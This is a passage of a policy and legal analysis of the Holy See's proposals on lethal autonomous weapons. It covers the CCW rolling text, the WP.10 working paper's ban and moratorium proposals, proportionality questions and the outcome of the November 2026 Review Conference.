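In August 2024 Balestrero appreciated the draft's references to "appropriate control" and "human judgement", but said the Holy See "would welcome more clarity and common understanding of these terms". The later phrase combined the two ideas without obviously meeting his request. It needed enough explanation that the Chair submitted a background paper on it in 2025, which Reaching Critical Will lists among that year's documents. The Holy See's own vocabulary is also unclear. "Adequate" is about as vague as "appropriate", and the Holy See has used "supervision", "oversight"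 and "control" in its texts without explaining whether they differ.

Clearer language on one point has since dropped out of the draft: the August 2024 requirement that the effects of LAWS be adequately "predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable". The four words describe different things:

- Predictable: the user can anticipate what the weapon will do in given conditions.
- Reliable: the weapon does it consistently.
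- Traceable: investigators can reconstruct what happened.
- Explainable: people can understand why the weapon did it.

Predictability and reliability would help a commander foresee an attack's effects. The other two would help establish who should answer for it afterwards.

The American objection that existing law did not require these properties has some merit. The basic rules of IHL do not use these words, and ordinary weapons sometimes miss. But a commander cannot compare expected civilian harm with military advantage without some idea of what the weapon will do, so the law seems to require a degree of predictability. The word "adequately" had also left room for imperfect weapons. The case for "explainable" is weaker, since investigators can often establish what a weapon hit, and who sent it there, without a full account of its software. There is no known Holy See comment on the deletion,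 but Leo's preference for systems with foreseeable consequences suggests that it would have wanted to keep at least the requirement of predictability.

### An operator with ten seconds

Suppose software scans drone footage of a town and proposes targets to an operator. For each proposal, the operator sees a vehicle and a confidence score, and has ten seconds to approve or reject the attack. That makes 360 proposals an hour. If one proposal in twenty is wrong, the operator has to catch eighteen mistakes an hour, with little information besides the score.

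Under the December 2025 wording of Box I, this system might not count as a LAWS, because a human operator intervenes before each attack. The requirement of context-appropriate judgement and control would then not apply to it.

The Holy See's argument applies to this case. PCh24.pl reports a warning in the 2026 paper that excessive reliance on automated assessments can weaken independent judgement even under formal oversight. In Pope Francis's terms, the operator chooses between two buttons but hardly decides anything. They can intervene, and the log will record their approval, so two of the five conditions are formally met. But they lack the time and information to judge who is in the vehicle or who is about to walk past it. The commander who set the pace is probably more to blame than the operator.

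Ten seconds is sometimes enough. A ship's crew may have no longer than that to stop an incoming missile, but the missile has nobody on board, and if the crew have already checked that the surrounding sea and air are clear, they have done most of the judging in advance. The operator over the town has no such preparation. For the operator's approval to be a real decision, the commander would have to slow the proposals down, provide a second source of information and let the operator reject a target without having to justify it. The Holy See has not set a minimum time or prescribed a procedure, so these measures are inferences from its argument.

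## What to ban, what to regulate and the call for a moratorium

A commander can give an operator more than ten seconds, but there may be weapons that nobody could use lawfully however much time they had. Box III of the rolling text would ban those weapons outright.

### The two tiers of Box III

The division in Box III between banning some autonomous weapons and limiting the use of the rest goes back to the report that the GGE adopted in May 2023. That report ruled out weapons that by their nature cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, and any others that nobody could use lawfully. A weapon is inherently indiscriminate if nobody can aim it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires. One example would be a drone that attacks any warm object. For other autonomous weapons, the report told states to limit,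 when necessary, the types of target and the duration, area and scale of the operation, and to train the operators.

An obvious criticism of the ban is that existing law already forbids states to use the prohibited weapons. Additional Protocol I prohibits indiscriminate attacks and weapons that cause superfluous injury, and customary law holds states outside the protocol to much the same rules. If a government believes its drone is lawful, a ban on unlawful drones gives it no reason to change its mind.

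Restating the law can still be useful when states disagree about what it implies for a new technology. The second tier's limits are also more specific than the general rules, which do not mention how long a munition may search for a target. In August 2026 the ICRC called the draft elements "a strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a binding instrument, though it wanted to strengthen them. One of its proposed additions, the ban on LAWS that are triggered by a person's presence, would be new law, because IHL generally allows soldiers to attack enemy soldiers.

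### A treaty, and a moratorium until then

In August 2024, the Holy See asked the GGE for a legally binding instrument and, in the meantime, an immediate moratorium. Balestrero cited a conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna that April as a sign of a growing "conscience publique" that nobody could ignore. The phrase echoes the "public conscience" of the Martens Clause. Monsignor Daniel Pacho, a Holy See official, repeated the call for a moratorium at the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026, Crux reported.

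The working paper for the Review Conference, numbered WP.10 and dated 19 November 2026, is more specific about what to ban. According to Catholic Culture, it asks states to stop developing and using LAWS for now, and to ban those that "target human beings" and those "whose use can be expected to cause accidental human casualties". A moratorium on all LAWS would already cover both groups, so the ban makes most sense as a permanent rule. InfoVaticana, drawing on a summary by Vatican News, reads the paper this way, with a treaty that would ban both groups and regulate all other LAWS.

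The argument for a moratorium now is that weapons are developing faster than legal and ethical safeguards, which leaves a "moral, legal and regulatory gap", PCh24.pl reports. Armies also plan their tactics and budgets around the weapons they have, so a ban gets harder to agree on with every year of use.

However, the moratorium would be broader than the treaty. A navy might have to switch off the automatic mode of its missile defences until the negotiations ended, even though the treaty would probably allow that mode. Under a consensus rule, the negotiations could take a very long time. A moratorium would also be hard to verify, since the difference between a drone that waits for permission and one that does not may be a software setting. The United States, meanwhile, was moving in the opposite direction. In January 2026, according to Crux, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the armed services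 to "more fully incorporate AI and Autonomy into military planning".

States that want a moratorium could start their own without waiting for the others. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, five years before other governments concluded a treaty banning them. It never joined that treaty, though, so a state that adopts a national moratorium may not go on to join a ban.

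WP.10 also revives a 2021 Holy See proposal for an International Organization for Artificial Intelligence, which InfoVaticana says would supervise the development of these systems. A two-tier treaty could use such a body, because someone would have to check which tier each weapon belongs in. Inspectors can count missiles, but they would need to see a drone's software to find out what it will attack without human approval. Armed forces keep that software secret, and it is unclear how the organisation would get access to it.

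### What WP.10 takes from *Magnifica humanitas*

Leo XIV released his first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), on 25 May 2026. An encyclical is an authoritative letter on Church teaching. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) quotes the encyclical's rule that nobody may leave the decision to use lethal force to "opaque or automated processes". The decision must remain under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control", a phrase that WP.10 repeats word for word. The argument that moral judgement is more than calculation also comes from the encyclical, as PCh24.pl shows.

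WP.10 also takes up Leo's call for AI to be "disarmed". According to PCh24.pl, this means accepting that people should hold back technical possibilities that threaten human dignity and the future of peace, or put them under common limits. This is a two-tier idea, although a very general one.

The legal proposals have other origins. The Holy See was already asking for a moratorium and an AI organisation in 2021. According to the US Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB), the encyclical's limits on force include human control over lethal force and a clear chain of responsibility leading to a human person. Neither requirement singles out weapons that target people or limits casualties. So WP.10 seems to draw on the encyclical much more for its moral reasoning than for its bans.

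WP.10 also does not address whether just war theory still holds, and it does not dispute the lawfulness of armed defence. InfoVaticana reports that Cardinal Michael Czerny, presenting the encyclical in Sofia that same week, said Leo considers the theory superseded. The encyclical itself acknowledges "self-defense in the strictest sense", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Pope’s Mandate on AI Is a Moral Safeguard for Our Times*. It would be odd for the Holy See to propose rules for regulating weapons if it rejected all armed self-defence.

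### Accidental casualties and proportionality

The proposed ban on weapons that can be expected to cause accidental casualties looks stricter than existing law. The rule of proportionality permits "incidental loss of civilian life" unless it is excessive, but WP.10's wording has no such allowance.

Suppose a commander can destroy an ammunition depot with either an ordinary bomb, which will probably kill three people in nearby houses, or an autonomous munition, which will probably kill one. If the depot is important enough, neither attack is disproportionate, and the rule of precaution favours the munition because it would probably do less harm. WP.10 would rule out the munition, so the commander would have to call off the attack or use the bomb, which would probably kill more people.

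This is a serious drawback, but a stricter rule for one kind of weapon is not unusual. The CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons forbids dropping them from aircraft on a military target within a concentration of civilians, however valuable the target. The Holy See could similarly defend its proposal by arguing that only a person can weigh a civilian's life, and that a weapon which acts after the person has stopped weighing should not operate where it is likely to kill civilians. WP.10 does not make that argument, but it would fit the paper's view of moral judgement.

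The scope of WP.10's ban depends heavily on the word "accidental". In the law of war, incidental harm is harm the attacker may foresee but does not aim at, whereas an accident usually means a mistake or a malfunction. On that reading, WP.10 would ban unreliable weapons and leave foreseen civilian deaths to the ordinary rules. But every weapon sometimes malfunctions or hits the wrong target. If a munition attacks the wrong object once in 500 flights, and half of those errors kill someone, an army that launches 1,000 of them should expect one accidental death. To avoid banning practically every LAWS, the rule would need a threshold or would have to apply to each attack separately.

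The phrase "human casualties" is also broader than "civilian casualties". In 2003, American Patriot batteries mistook a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 for missiles and killed three aircrew. Such deaths do not count under the proportionality rule because the victims were not civilians, but they apparently would under WP.10 if the system were a LAWS.

### Prohibition in New York, restrictions in Geneva

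In New York the Holy See has often asked only for a ban. In autumn 2024 it welcomed the UN Secretary-General's recommendation of a treaty, by 2026, prohibiting LAWS that operate "without human control or supervision". On 22 May 2025 it supported a treaty prohibiting LAWS by 2026, without that qualifier. LiCAS News, a Catholic news service, reports that Archbishop Gabriele Caccia, who represented the Holy See in New York, backed making it illegal to develop, deploy or use them. In Geneva, by contrast, Merlo reported that Balestrero asked the GGE in March 2024 to prioritize both prohibition and regulation. That August Balestrero spoke of prohibitions and restrictions.

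The Secretary-General's recommendation explains part of the difference. *A New Agenda for Peace*, António Guterres's policy brief of July 2023, proposed prohibiting LAWS that function without human control or oversight and that cannot comply with IHL, and regulating all other autonomous weapons. The autumn 2024 statement endorsed the prohibition but did not mention the regulation. Guterres still wanted both in August 2026, when he and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, renewed their call for "specific prohibitions and restrictions" in a joint statement that Silverman quotes.

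The qualifier "without human control" reconciles the New York statement with the Holy See's position in Geneva, provided that it means something narrower than "autonomous". All LAWS can attack without an operator's intervention. If that alone meant a lack of control, the treaty would ban them all and have nothing left to regulate. If people can also control a weapon by limiting where, when and what it attacks, a munition with tight limits could stay legal.

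The May 2025 statement is harder to reconcile because on its face it supports a total ban, although its next sentence asks for meaningful human control over life and death, which may imply the same qualifier. Popes also use the shorter version. On 30 October 2026 Leo urged states to take concrete measures to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, according to ABC Color's *El papa exhorta a que adopten medidas concretas para prohibir las armas* (2026). Less than three weeks later, WP.10 proposed regulating some of these weapons.

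The qualifier also fails to cover WP.10's ban on targeting people, which would apply even to a weapon under fairly close human control.

### Three weapons under three sets of rules

The three weapons below illustrate the differences. No known Holy See text classifies them, so the last column applies WP.10's wording to them.

| Weapon | Existing IHL | Rolling text | WP.10's proposed treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
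| Ship's missile defence | Lawful with ordinary precautions | Regulated, if it counts as a LAWS | Regulated, unless accidental casualties are likely |
| Anti-radar munition near a town | Lawful if expected civilian harm is not excessive and the crew take precautions | Regulated | Banned if it can be expected to kill bystanders |
| Drone that hunts people by profile | Lawful only if its users can comply with distinction and the other rules | Banned if nobody could use it lawfully, otherwise regulated | Banned |

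On the open sea, an automatic gun that shoots down missiles endangers few people. Under the September 2026 wording, it could still count as a LAWS, because a gun that can hit a missile can usually hit a crewed aircraft. The crew could meet the second tier's limits by setting the gun to fire only at fast objects on a collision course and turning off automatic mode when airliners are near. WP.10 would probably have the same result once a treaty was in force, but the moratorium would stop the gun's use until then.

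The anti-radar munition circles until it detects a radar signal and then dives at the source. Near a town, it might attack a civilian airport's radar by mistake, or hit the intended radar and kill people in the next street. A commander could lawfully accept some risk to civilians to destroy a radar that guides missiles against dozens of aircraft. The rolling text would leave that judgement to the commander but limit the munition's search area and flight time. If the casualty ban in WP.10 includes foreseen harm, the attack would be illegal once a bystander's death was likely. It is less clear whether the munition "targets" the radar's crew, since it homes in on the signal but will probably kill them.

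Suppose the drone is programmed to target adults carrying rifles. Existing law does not specifically prohibit this, since enemy soldiers are lawful targets. But a farmer may carry a rifle, and a soldier with a rifle may be surrendering. Under the rolling text, a government could insist that its software recognises these cases and keep the drone in the regulated tier, and other governments would have little chance to test the claim. WP.10 would avoid this argument because it would ban the drone for targeting people, however well the software worked.

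### Other positions on a treaty

The ICRC is closest to the Holy See on weapons that target people. In their August statement, Guterres and Spoljaric described "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" as a moral red line. Since 2021, the ICRC has recommended a ban on such weapons, another on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand or predict, and limits on the rest. The second ban addresses some of the same danger as WP.10's casualty ban, but it applies when users cannot foresee the effects, whether or not anyone is likely to die. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) explains the concern that users will probably not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where. It also urges states to use the Review Conference to launch negotiations on a new protocol.

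Human Rights Watch also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that inherently operate without meaningful human control, and to regulate the rest. In May 2026 it counted 130 states in favour of a binding instrument. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a lower figure for the middle of the Review Conference, but the two counts may cover different forums.

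In September 2025, a smaller group of 42 states said they were prepared to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, as Reaching Critical Will reported. Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland's *Working paper* (2025) resubmitted the joint statement that November with 44 names, including France, Germany, Italy and Pakistan. The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel, the United Kingdom and the Holy See were not on the list. Palestine, which is a UN observer like the Holy See, was on it, so observer status did not prevent anyone from joining. The Holy See has given no known reason for its absence.

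Russia holds that existing IHL is sufficient, and the United States has long argued that it already provides the necessary framework. In a 2018 paper to the GGE, the United States also suggested that autonomous functions could reduce civilian casualties. The argument that existing law is enough is fairly strong against the rolling text's prohibitions, which mostly repeat that law. It is much weaker against a ban on targeting people, because supporters of that ban object that existing law allows too much. To answer that objection, opponents have to argue that such weapons would do more good than harm, or that a ban would restrain only the states that obey it.

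### The Review Conference of November 2026

Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia blocked the agenda when the conference opened on 16 November. Løvold favours a treaty, and parts of his account rely on what delegates told him. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts were in square brackets. Some delegations wanted to "consider and formulate" an instrument instead of negotiating a protocol, and another sentence suggested that the instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law. WP.10 is dated that Thursday, so it had little time to influence the result.

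On Friday, delegates discussed a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain. The pro-treaty states then gave up the commitment to a protocol and accepted an instrument that could contain both binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning, the text still contained a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

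The parties therefore agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status is unsettled. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) likewise attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia, and says the agreement left open whether future measures would be binding. The decision does not rule out a two-tier treaty but no longer commits the parties to negotiating any prohibitions or restrictions. Løvold reports no agreement on a moratorium.

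Stop Killer Robots' director, Nicole van Rooijen, said the delay put civilians at risk. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, predicted years of discussion with no meaningful solution. Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people from these weapons would have to pursue rules outside the CCW. Russia or the United States could still block any attempt within the CCW to make the instrument binding.
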